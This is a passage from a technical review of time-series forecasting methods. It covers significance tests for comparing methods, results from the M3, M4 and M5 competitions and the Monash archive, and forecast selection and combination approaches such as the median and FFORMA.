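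One series often contains too little data for a clear result. Monahan and da Silva found significant differences between methods at only 83 of 425 air-quality stations. The rankings changed more between the two designs at the other 342 stations, where the methods were closer in accuracy. Many of the changes in the top-ranked method were therefore between methods of similar accuracy, and choosing the wrong one would have added little error.

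### Two methods across many series

With many series, the forecaster can calculate one error per method on each series and test the paired differences. The sign test counts the series on which each method has the lower error. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks separately for the series on which each method has the lower error.

Suppose method A's MASE is lower than B's by 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 on five series and higher by 0.02 on a sixth. B wins only on the series with the smallest difference, so B's rank sum is 1 out of 21. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.06, while the sign test, which uses only the number of wins (five out of six), gives 0.22.

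The Wilcoxon test needs errors on a common scale, because it ranks the differences across series. It also assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. This assumption fails if one method is slightly better on most series but much worse on a few, in which case the sign test is safer.

Both tests assume that the series are independent, which is often their least realistic assumption. Because neighbouring stations are similar, Monahan and da Silva resampled whole countries when they calculated confidence intervals. Their 95 per cent interval for the share of stations with a new winner runs from 22 to 48 per cent. Treating the 425 stations as independent would have given about 31 to 40 per cent.

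### Testing a whole pool

With nine methods there are 36 pairs to compare. If all nine were equally accurate, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would produce 1.8 false differences on average. The Friedman test therefore begins with a single question: whether the methods differ at all. It ranks the k methods on each of N series, with 1 for the best, and calculates each method's mean rank R. As *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) sets out, the statistic is

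Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

If the methods are equally accurate, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. As a rule of thumb, this approximation needs more than 10 series and more than 5 methods. Iman and Davenport's version, (N − 1)Q / (N(k − 1) − Q), is less likely to miss real differences. The test uses only ranks, so the errors don't have to share a scale or be normally distributed, but the series must again be independent.

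The Friedman test does not show which methods differ. Researchers often follow it with the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The multiplier q adjusts for the number of comparisons and is 3.10 for nine methods at the 5 per cent level. The critical difference is then 1.2 ranks with 100 series, 0.38 with 1,000 and 0.038 with 100,000.

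"Multiple comparisons with the best" is a closely related test that compares each method only with the one that has the best mean rank. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) introduced it to forecasting in *The M3 Competition* because the original M3 analysis contained no formal tests. They confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others, but found that the data did not prove M3's conclusion that a combination beats the methods in it. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) shows the usual plot of each method's mean rank, with a shaded band around the best one. Methods outside the band are significantly worse than the best.

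### How a third method changes the order

A serious flaw of mean ranks is that the result for two methods depends on the other methods in the test. If A beats B on three series out of five, A has the better mean rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Adding a method C that comes last on those three series and between B and A on the other two raises A's mean rank to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B now ranks ahead of A.

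| | A, without C | B, without C | A, with C | B, with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Series 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although the forecasts from A and B have not changed. Five series are too few for a significant difference, but with 500 series in the same proportions, both results become significant. Without C, A beats B on 300 series and loses on 200, which is a highly significant advantage for A. With C, the mean ranks differ by 0.2 in favour of B, which exceeds the critical difference of 0.15, so B is significantly better than A.

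Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give several examples of this problem with classifiers. In one, classifiers A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so they are equally good. When three other classifiers are added, the mean-rank test finds a significant difference between A and B. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a researcher could produce such a result by testing a new method together with several weaker variants of it. The variants can rank between the new method and its rival on datasets where the new method wins, which widens the gap in rank, but they rank below both where it loses, which leaves the gap unchanged.

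Extra methods can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between A and B 94 per cent of the time. With three other methods included that never ranked between A and B, the mean-rank test detected it less than 5 per cent of the time. The gap in mean rank between A and B was the same, but the threshold for five methods was more than twice as high. On 54 real datasets, one pair of classifiers differed significantly in seven of ten tests that each included two other classifiers.

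Each pair of methods is best compared with a test that uses only those two methods, either the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, followed by a correction for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of pairs, so with nine methods a p-value must be below 0.05 / 36 = 0.0014. Holm's correction detects more differences with the same protection against false ones. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 36, the next with 0.05 / 35, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) follows this procedure in a comparison that includes ETS, ARIMA and TBATS. It leaves out the monthly M4 series because such a large dataset would have dominated the result.

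To find which members of the pool beat seasonal naive, the forecaster needs only eight comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.006. Pairwise tests do not always produce a single ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The forecaster then has to choose by average scaled error or cost.

### Significance and useful size

With enough series, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. If one method beats another on 50.5 per cent of 100,000 independent series, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. Hewamalage and colleagues correctly regard such results as reliable evidence of a small difference, but the difference may be too small to affect any order or staffing decision. A planner learns more from the size of the improvement in scaled error, with a confidence interval, than from the p-value.

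A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally accurate, as *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) notes of the Nemenyi test. The test may have had too little data to detect a difference. To show that a method that needs little compute is as good as one that needs more, the forecaster needs an equivalence test. The usual version is two one-sided tests, where the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance.

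Suppose the slower method has an average MASE 0.004 lower than the faster one, with a standard error of 0.002. The difference is just significant at the 5 per cent level, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.007. If the organisation has decided that differences below 0.02 do not matter, the two methods are equivalent for its purposes and it can use the faster one.

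## Results from forecasting competitions and public archives

The best-known large comparisons of these methods are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982, and a 2021 archive from Monash University. These results all predate 2025. They compare the classical methods with each other and with earlier machine learning, but not with today's pretrained models. The first competition covered 1,001 series, and its organisers concluded that statistically complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones.

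### M3 (2000)

Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared 24 methods on 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. Each method forecast from a single origin, 18 months ahead for monthly series, six years for yearly ones and eight steps for the rest.

Theta had the lowest sMAPE in the M3 competition, 13.01 per cent. The commercial programs Forecast Pro and ForecastX followed with 13.19 and 13.49, and an automatic ARIMA procedure scored 14.01. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, attribute Theta's success mainly to its halved trend. They built a simpler method that adds half the average past change and one moving-average term, and takes logarithms of most series. On the yearly M3 series it scored 16.10, against 16.72 for their version of Theta and 16.00 for Theta with logarithms. When they dropped the last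 observation of every series and retested, the simpler method was ahead, with 15.61 against 15.91. The ranking of methods a few tenths of a point apart on M3 can therefore depend on the forecast origin.

Hyndman and Khandakar report that exponential smoothing (ETS) models beat ARIMA on the seasonal M3 series, while ARIMA did better on the annual ones. In a 2001 commentary, Hyndman speculated that having more models to choose from harms ARIMA's forecasts. In his view, a short series contains too little information to identify the right model among hundreds, and the smaller ETS family already describes almost all business and economic series. The annual result fits this explanation, because annual data need no seasonal orders, which leaves 36 combinations of orders instead of 324 under the default limits of `auto.arima`.

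Later runs of the R functions on all the M3 series gave an sMAPE of 13.07 for `ets` and 13.57 for `auto.arima`. The original Theta forecasts scored 12.76 under the same calculation.

### M4 (2018)

M4 was open to anyone between January and May 2018. The organisers drew 100,000 series from a database of 900,000 and kept the later values secret. The shortest yearly series had 13 observations and the shortest hourly one had 700. Entrants forecast 6 years, 8 quarters, 18 months, 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours ahead, from one origin per series.

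*M4 methods*, a copy of the organisers' repository notes, lists 49 valid entries, ten benchmarks and two standards of comparison. The standards were ETS and auto-ARIMA. The benchmarks included simple, Holt and damped smoothing, which used the same seasonal adjustment as Naive2, and "Comb", the plain average of these three. The organisers published these scores for all 100,000 series:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
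|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 14.66 | 2.057 | 1.078 |
| Naive | 14.21 | 2.044 | 1.058 |
| Naive2 | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |
| Simple smoothing | 13.09 | 1.885 | 0.975 |
| Holt | 13.78 | 1.772 | 0.971 |
| ETS | 12.73 | 1.680 | 0.908 |
| Damped trend | 12.66 | 1.683 | 0.907 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 12.67 | 1.666 | 0.903 |
| Comb | 12.56 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |

The best four single methods score almost the same. Theta has the lowest sMAPE of the four but the highest MASE, so their order depends on the measure. Differences between implementations of the same method can be larger than the gaps between methods. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) describes a Python rebuild of the M4 benchmarks whose OWA on the yearly series differed from the published value by 4.8 per cent for Holt and 2.6 per cent for damped smoothing, while Theta and ETS are only 1.2 per cent apart. Scores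 also depend on the sample. When *Foundation or Formula?* re-scored 1,000 monthly series in 2026, the M4 entries' OWA changed by up to 0.03, as much as the gaps between them.

Of the 49 entries in the M4 competition, 32 failed to beat Comb. Six entries used only machine learning, and all six did worse than Comb, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that only one of the six beat Naive2. The organisers' own two basic neural networks had OWAs of 1.48 and 1.64. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and had an OWA of 0.821, ahead of FFORMA.

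The next table gives OWA by frequency, relative to Naive2 on the same series.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.59 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Simple smoothing | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Holt | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
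| Damped trend | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Theta | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| ETS | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.58 |

On yearly series, most of the gain in accuracy comes from extending only part of the trend. Simple exponential smoothing has no trend and does no better than the naive forecast. Holt's method extends the full trend, which lowers MASE by 11 per cent but leaves sMAPE unchanged. Theta, which halves the slope, does best.

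On daily series, no method in the table improves on the naive forecast by more than half a per cent, and auto-ARIMA is 4 per cent worse. Castle and colleagues expected this, because the daily data are largely financial and therefore close to random walks.

Only 414 of the 100,000 series are hourly, but these have strong daily cycles and the choice of method matters most for them. Auto-ARIMA beats Naive2 by 42 per cent, and seasonal naive beats it by 37 per cent without estimating any parameters. Theta only matches Naive2. Holt does very badly, probably because it extends the slope between neighbouring hours over 48 steps.

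### The Monash archive (2021)

Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021) collected 20 datasets and six very long single series in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, mainly to test models that learn from many related series at once. The final version has 25 datasets. Godahewa and colleagues ran the classical methods from the R forecast package with one fixed origin per series. They kept the competitions' horizons where these existed, and otherwise forecast 12 months ahead for monthly data, 8 weeks for weekly, 30 days for daily and one week for hourly.

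The ETS and ARIMA results cover yearly, quarterly, monthly and daily data, and the TBATS results cover weekly and hourly data, so no dataset has results for both ETS and TBATS. The table gives the mean MASE for the datasets with ETS and ARIMA results.

| Dataset | Theta | ETS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly | 2.774 | 2.860 | 3.417 |
| M4 yearly | 3.375 | 3.444 | 3.876 |
| Tourism yearly | 3.015 | 3.395 | 3.775 |
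| M3 quarterly | 1.117 | 1.170 | 1.240 |
| M4 quarterly | 1.231 | 1.161 | 1.228 |
| Tourism quarterly | 1.661 | 1.592 | 1.782 |
| M3 monthly | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| M4 monthly | 0.970 | 0.948 | 0.962 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.649 | 1.526 | 1.589 |
| CIF 2016 monthly (banking and artificial series) | 0.997 | 0.841 | 0.929 |
| Hospital monthly | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.787 |
| Car parts monthly | 0.914 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
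| NN5 daily (cash withdrawals) | 0.885 | 0.865 | 1.013 |
| M4 daily | 1.153 | 1.239 | 1.179 |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 1.231 | 0.890 |

Theta has the lowest error of the three on eight datasets, including all the yearly ones. ETS is best on six and ARIMA on one. Godahewa and colleagues write that Theta was the second-worst method overall and that ETS and ARIMA both outperformed it, which contradicts their own numbers.

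In this table ETS beats ARIMA on the yearly M3 series, whereas Hyndman and Khandakar found that ARIMA did better. But the table's ARIMA score on the yearly M4 series, 3.876, is 14 per cent above the 3.402 that the M4 organisers published for auto-ARIMA, while the ETS scores agree. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) reports 3.401 for `auto.arima` from a third run. Godahewa and colleagues probably used different settings for ARIMA, so their yearly M3 result is weak evidence against the older one. In the official M4 results ARIMA is slightly ahead of ETS on yearly series, which is consistent with Hyndman and Khandakar's finding.

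The next table covers the weekly and hourly datasets. The last column is ARIMA with Fourier terms.

| Dataset | Simple smoothing | Theta | TBATS | ARIMA with Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN5 weekly | 0.903 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| M4 weekly | 0.587 | 0.546 | 0.504 | 0.550 |
| M4 hourly | 11.607 | 11.524 | 2.663 | 13.557 |
| Electricity hourly | 4.544 | 4.545 | 3.690 | 4.602 |
| Traffic hourly | 1.922 | 1.922 | 2.482 | 2.535 |

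TBATS leads on four of the five datasets. Its largest lead is on the hourly M4 series, where its error is less than a quarter of Theta's. The exception is traffic, which consists of road occupancy rates from 862 sensors around San Francisco. Its mean error there is 29 per cent above that of simple smoothing, although its median error is 24 per cent below. TBATS is therefore more accurate than simple smoothing on a typical road but far off on some others. An organisation that runs TBATS unattended needs a check for these cases, such as a comparison with the seasonal naive forecast.

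The lead on hourly data is also less impressive than it looks, because the competing methods were weak. Simple smoothing scored almost the same as the naive forecast did in M4 (11.608), so it was in effect forecasting a flat line, and Theta was little better. Godahewa and colleagues limited ARIMA with Fourier terms to a single pair of waves and note that tuning might improve it. In the official M4 results for the same hourly series, seasonal naive had a MASE of 1.193 and auto-ARIMA 0.943. Both used only the 24-hour cycle and were far more accurate than TBATS was in this comparison.

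The archive includes one model fitted to all the series of a dataset together, a linear regression on past values. It beat every classical method on the three hourly datasets, including traffic (MASE 1.281), and on car parts (MASE 0.755). Theta beat it on yearly and monthly M4 data. Such regressions do well where the series resemble each other or are long enough to supply many past values.

### M5 (2020)

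M5 switched to related series of this kind. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, which make 30,490 series at the lowest level and about 42,000 after adding totals by product, department, store and state. Entrants forecast 28 days ahead. Unlike in M4, they also had prices, promotions and a calendar of events. The accuracy score was a weighted RMSSE that gave more weight to products with higher sales value.

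The strongest benchmark used only past sales, chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store, and added up the forecasts to get the totals.

| Forecast | Weighted RMSSE | Share of the 5,507 teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.752 | 48.4% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 35.8% |
| Exponential smoothing, summed | 0.671 | 7.5% |
| Winning entry | 0.520 | |

Only 415 teams beat exponential smoothing, although every team could use more information than that method does. Many entrants were amateurs on the competition website Kaggle, which partly explains the low success rate. But the result also shows that a more complex model can easily be less accurate than a well-chosen classical one. The naive forecast did badly partly because it repeated the last day's sales for four weeks, and the training data end on a Sunday, a busy shopping day.

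The best teams won by a wide margin. YeonJun In's winning entry had an error 22 per cent below that of exponential smoothing, and all the leading entries used machine learning, mostly LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence. This reverses the M4 result, for reasons that lie largely in the data:

- The series were related. A single model trained on all of them can learn from thousands of products how sales respond to a weekend or a holiday. Godahewa and colleagues add that training across series makes it possible to control a model's complexity for the whole collection, where a separate model per series easily overfits. M4 series were mostly unrelated and ended on different, undisclosed dates.
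- Prices, promotions and events explain changes in sales that a univariate method can only notice afterwards.
- Many products sell nothing on most days. One such series contains too little information to estimate a seasonal pattern, but all the products in a department together contain plenty.

The advantage was largest for totals, such as all sales in a state, and only a few per cent for single products in single stores, where most of the variation is noise that no method can predict. A firm that orders stock product by product would have gained much less than 22 per cent.

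### Re-runs in 2025 and 2026

Martínez and Frías tested whether decision trees can serve as an automated univariate method. They fitted a separate model to each of the 23,000 yearly and 24,000 quarterly M4 series, using only that series' past values. A tree predicts averages of values it has seen, so it cannot forecast beyond the historical range, and in about 76 per cent of the yearly series the test values left that range. They therefore subtracted the mean of the recent values from each training example and added it back to the forecast. This cut the mean MASE of a single tree from 7.90 to 3.39. A random forest, which averages 500 such trees, compared with the R functions as follows:

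| Mean MASE | Random forest | `ets` | `auto.arima` |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 yearly | 3.170 | 3.444 | 3.401 |
| M4 quarterly | 1.203 | 1.161 | 1.165 |

The forest is 7 per cent better than ARIMA on yearly data and 4 per cent worse than ETS on quarterly data. Martínez and Frías chose the trend adjustment by its score on the same yearly test data, which favours their method. The bias is probably small, because there were 23,000 series and only five adjustments to choose from. A more important limit is that the result provides little evidence about seasonal series, since on yearly M4 data `ets` and `auto.arima` lose less accuracy from missing seasonality than from misjudging the trend.

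Google's *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) reports better accuracy on 42 Monash datasets than ETS, ARIMA, TBATS and several neural networks, including DeepAR, N-BEATS and PatchTST. The method removes holiday effects, spikes, seasonal patterns and sudden level shifts in turn, fits an auto-ARIMA model to what remains, and adds the seasonal and holiday effects back. This addresses several known weaknesses of the plain pool. But Google sells the software, and some of the archive's classical scores come from weakly configured models, such as the ARIMA with one pair of Fourier waves, so the margin over a carefully configured pool is probably smaller. The speed is harder to dispute. Google puts it at 100 million series in an hour and a half, or over 18,000 a second.

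### How far the best method depends on the data

Forecasters usually conclude from these results that no method is best on all data. The M4 table by frequency supports this. Among its eight methods, Theta is best on yearly data, ETS on quarterly, auto-ARIMA on monthly and hourly, and damped smoothing on weekly.

Most of these wins are tiny, however. Choosing the best of the eight methods for each frequency with hindsight would have lowered the overall OWA only from Theta's 0.897 to about 0.890. For yearly, quarterly or monthly data, the choice between Theta, damped smoothing, ETS and auto-ARIMA matters little on average. Avoiding a method that does not suit the data matters much more, and four properties of the series account for most of the large differences between methods.

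Forecasting methods barely improve on the naive forecast for daily financial series. They improve on it much more for hourly series, where a method that ignores the daily cycle can have several times the error of one that uses it.

**Seasonality.** Strong, stable cycles favour ARIMA and seasonal naive in the hourly M4 data. Naive2, Theta and the simple smoothing methods use a seasonality test that missed the pattern in the short example series. On the M4 series, however, Castle and colleagues found that the test detects seasonality too often, because it assumes that neighbouring observations are barely correlated when they are highly correlated.

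Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 yearly series of 28 observations that grew at a roughly constant percentage rate. When growth averaged 1 per cent a year, Theta had a MASE of 2.46 and their log-based method 2.44. At 5 per cent, the scores were 6.44 and 4.82. Theta fits a straight line, so its forecasts fall behind when growth compounds quickly. Taking logarithms first removes much of the problem.

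**Length.** More history does not always help. In the same simulations, Theta had an sMAPE of 28.2 when it used 250 past observations and 17.1 when it used only the last 40, because a line through 250 years of compound growth is much too flat for the final years. For ARIMA, a longer series should make it easier to choose among many models. The seasonal results are consistent with this. ETS leads ARIMA by 6 per cent in MASE on the quarterly M3 series, which have at most 72 observations, and by 1 per cent on the monthly ones, which have up to 144. In the official M4 results for monthly series, some of which have over 2,000 observations, ARIMA is 2 per cent ahead. The collections differ in other ways, so length is only a likely cause.

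### The objection that competition data are unrepresentative

Brundage (2019), a practitioner, welcomed M4 in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* but saw differences between the competition and forecasting at work. Other practitioners complained that only 5 per cent of the M4 series are weekly, daily or hourly, although businesses now record much of their data at these frequencies. They also complained that entrants had no information on prices, promotions or product hierarchy, which a company would normally have.

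The archive provides evidence on the first complaint. Godahewa and colleagues measured five features of each series, including trend, seasonal strength and entropy, which is high when a series is hard to predict. Most of the M competition series have strong trends and high correlation between neighbouring values. The series for hospital data, car parts and Wikipedia page views are much more irregular.

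Competition results carry over to some datasets but not others. On hospital data, Theta, ETS and ARIMA finish in the same order as on the monthly M3 series. On Wikipedia page views, the error of ETS is 38 per cent higher than ARIMA's and 33 per cent higher than that of simple smoothing, one of the candidates inside `ets`. ETS also has the highest median error, so a few extreme pages do not explain the result. The M4 results would not lead one to expect a failure this large, since ETS is within 2 per cent of the best single method there.

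The M4 organisers accepted both complaints and designed M5 partly in response, using hierarchical daily data from one retailer, along with prices and promotions. The best machine learning entries clearly beat the classical methods once they had related series and outside information, which supports the critics on one point. However, more than nine in ten teams could not beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. The M3 and M4 rankings are therefore a reasonable guide for monthly, quarterly and yearly business series with a visible trend or season. M5 is more relevant to a firm with sparse daily sales, and the Wikipedia results are more relevant to one with erratic web traffic.

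## Choosing one method or averaging the pool

A pool produces several forecasts for every series, but the organisation needs only one. The usual ways to get a single forecast differ in what they learn from past data and in how many methods they run for each new forecast.

| Approach | Information it uses | Methods to run for a new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One method for all series | An earlier comparison | One |
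| Best method per series on a holdout | Recent errors on that series | All on the holdout, then one |
| Selection by features | A model trained on many series | One |
| Equal weights | None | All |
| Median | None | All |
| Learned weights | A model trained on many series | All |

### Choosing a single method

Using one sensible method for every series is a fairly strong choice. In M4, picking the best method for each data frequency with hindsight would have lowered OWA by less than 1 per cent. Any larger gain has to come from using differences between individual series.

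A holdout is the direct way to find those differences. The forecaster withholds the last part of each series, forecasts it with every method and keeps the method with the lowest error. If year 3 of the example series is the holdout, the mean absolute error is 18.75 for naive, 9.25 for seasonal naive and 0.75 for seasonal naive with drift. The forecaster therefore keeps seasonal naive with drift, which also does best in year 4.

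Real holdouts are noisier. Suppose method A's error is truly 5 per cent lower than B's, but the measured gap has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across holdouts. If the gap is normally distributed, a single holdout picks A only 57 per cent of the time. Averaging the gap over twelve independent holdouts would raise this to 72 per cent, but successive forecast origins overlap, so the real figure is lower. Selection is also unreliable in recent software. In the 4Cast Lab tests, the model that cross-validation selected was significantly worse than the benchmark more often than it was significantly better.

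Feature-based selection learns from many series at once. A feature is a number computed from a series, such as its length, the strength of its trend or its first autocorrelation. Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos proposed FFORMS (feature-based forecast model selection) in 2018. It trains a random forest to predict from such features which method will be the most accurate. It uses 26 features and 9 methods for yearly series, and 30 features and 14 methods for quarterly and monthly ones. According to Hyndman (2019), in *fforma talk*, the main practical advantage of FFORMS is that the slow training happens in advance, so only the selected method has to be run on each new series.

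The weakness of FFORMS is that its training label records only the most accurate method for each series. In *FFORMPP*, Talagala, Li and Kang (2019) give the example of a series on which a random walk with drift has an error of 1.30, a random walk 1.31 and white noise (a forecast of the historical mean) 3.4. The label treats the random walk and white noise as equally wrong, although the random walk is almost as accurate as the best method. Talagala, Li and Kang tried using the forest's probabilities as combination weights, but these were mostly close to 0 or 1, and accuracy did not improve.

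### Why averaging reduces the error

In the example, third-quarter sales are 172 and the two forecasts are 161 and 180, so the errors are 11 and 8 units, or 9.5 on average. The mean of the forecasts is 170.5, which misses by 1.5 units. The errors partly cancel because one forecast is too low and the other too high.

If both forecasts are on the same side, nothing cancels. Forecasts of 161 and 168 average 164.5, and the error of 7.5 equals the average of 11 and 4. No other case exists, so for n forecasts F₁ to Fₙ of an actual value y,

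|mean of F − y| ≤ (|F₁ − y| + … + |Fₙ − y|) / n

This is the triangle inequality. It also holds for unequal positive weights that add up to one, if the right-hand side uses the same weights. Because it holds for every forecast, it holds for the MAE and the MASE over a collection of series. The error of the average is therefore never larger than the expected error of a member picked at random.

The guarantee that the mean forecast's error is no larger than the average error of the individual forecasts does not hold for every error measure. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 100 and 300 have sMAPEs of 0 and 100 per cent, which average 50 per cent, but the mean forecast of 200 has an sMAPE of 67 per cent.

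The average does not always beat the best method in the pool. If two methods forecast 171 and 190 and the actual value is 172, the average of 180.5 misses by 8.5 units, while the first forecast misses by 1. Selecting one method would be more accurate if the forecaster could reliably identify the best one in advance, and in a 2026 simulation auto-ARIMA beat a combination. The case for averaging is that holdouts and features identify the best method only some of the time.

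For squared errors the gain has an exact size. Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, give the decomposition:

squared error of the combination = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the combination

The two forecasts of 161 and 180 have squared errors of 121 and 64, or 92.5 on average. Each forecast is 9.5 units from their mean, so their average squared distance from it is 9.5², or 90.25. Subtracting this from 92.5 leaves 2.25, the squared error of the mean forecast, which misses by 1.5. The average squared distance from the mean measures the diversity of the pool. It is zero for two methods that always produce the same forecast, so averaging them does not reduce the error.

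### The median and failing members

Unlike the mean, the median forecast can have a larger error than its members have on average. For example, forecasts of 172, 180 and 181 miss an actual value of 172 by 0, 8 and 9 units, or 5.7 on average, but their median, 180, misses by 8. The median's error is never more than twice the members' average error, because at least half the members are on the same side of the actual value as the median and at least as far from it.

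The median's advantage over the mean appears when a method in the pool fails. If four methods forecast 168, 170, 175 and 1,700, the mean is 553 and the median is 172.5. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so one wild forecast cannot move it outside the range of the other three. Two wild forecasts in the same direction can move it far from the other two. If the third method had forecast 1,750, the median would be 935.

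Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, took the median of four methods and came sixth in M4 for both point forecasts and prediction intervals. The methods are `auto.arima`, ETS, a version of Theta that estimates θ for each series, and complex exponential smoothing (CES), which can move gradually between a level and a trend instead of choosing one. For the intervals, they took the median of the four upper limits and the median of the four lower limits. The table shows how much higher each alternative's error was than the median's, in per cent.

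| | ETS | CES | Auto-ARIMA | Theta version | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE, all series | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| MASE, all series | 7.7 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MASE, yearly | 11.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| MASE, monthly | 3.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 7.2 | −0.3 |
| MASE, hourly | 15.4 | 72.8 | −3.9 | 22.8 | 5.7 |

The median forecast beat every member overall, although the Theta version alone was as good on yearly series and `auto.arima` was better on hourly ones. Petropoulos and Svetunkov credit part of their success to using the median, but over all series the plain mean was almost as accurate. The difference was large only on hourly data, where CES did badly. The median protects against an extreme forecast from one member, which is useful when thousands of series run unattended and nobody will notice a forecast of 1,700.

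This protection matters more when the pool is larger and less carefully chosen. Talagala and colleagues averaged the M4 forecasts of every method available to them, seven for yearly series and ten for the other frequencies. One method was white noise, which had a MASE of 6.50 on quarterly series, compared with 1.16 for the best method. The mean of all ten quarterly forecasts had a MASE of 1.58. This is below the methods' average MASE of 1.93, as the inequality requires, but seven of the ten methods did better than the mean. The median of the ten forecasts had a MASE of 1.22.

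### Learned weights

Giving better methods more weight may reduce the error variance only slightly. Suppose two methods have unbiased errors with variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 72 and 28 per cent, and they give a variance of 0.966. Equal weights give 0.988, about 2 per cent more. The forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors, and a poor estimate can easily raise the variance by more than 2 per cent. *Forecast combinations*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, notes that the simple average has proven hard to beat in the decades since Bates and Granger's 1969 paper on combining forecasts.

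FFORMA reduces the estimation problem by learning the weights from many series together:

1. Remove the last h observations from each training series.
2. Compute 42 features from the rest of each series, forecast the removed values with all nine methods and record the errors.
3. Train XGBoost to give each method a score based on the features, so that the weighted forecasts have the lowest average loss.
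4. For a new series, compute the features, obtain the scores, run the methods and average their forecasts.

*Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) explains that a softmax function turns the scores into weights. The function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 1, 0.5 and −1 become weights of 57, 35 and 8 per cent. The training series can be the same ones that need forecasts, so a firm with thousands of series can train on its own data. This causes no leakage because the training uses only observations before the forecast origin.

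According to its abstract, *FFORMA* outperformed a simple combination and the most popular individual methods. *FRANS* (2022), which builds on it, reports that FFORMA was 10 per cent more accurate than selecting one method. The M4 results that Talagala and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. The last column below averages the first three, weighted by the number of series.

| MASE on M4 | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All three |
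|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.97 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.95 |
| Random walk with drift | 3.07 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| Theta | 3.37 | 1.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| ETS | 3.44 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 3.40 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.59 |
| FFORMS (selection) | 3.17 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| Mean of all methods | 4.09 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.98 |
| Median of all methods | 3.29 | 1.22 | 0.95 | 1.58 |
| Median of the four with the lowest predicted errors | 3.07 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.48 |
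| FFORMA | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.47 |

Selection by features was only about 1 per cent better than using `auto.arima` on everything, and FFORMA was 7 per cent better. The second-last row is Talagala and colleagues' own method, FFORMPP, which predicts every method's error from the features, then takes the median forecast of the four methods with the lowest predicted errors. It almost matches FFORMA without any weights, so most of the gain seems to come from leaving out unsuitable methods and averaging the rest. When FFORMPP used only the method with the lowest predicted error, its MASE was 1.64, worse than `auto.arima`'s.

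M4's third-placed entry supports the same reading. Its developers grouped the series by frequency, trend and seasonality, and picked a pool for each group by hand from holdout results (*Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*). The entry's MASE on the same three frequencies was 1.50, within about 2 per cent of FFORMA's.

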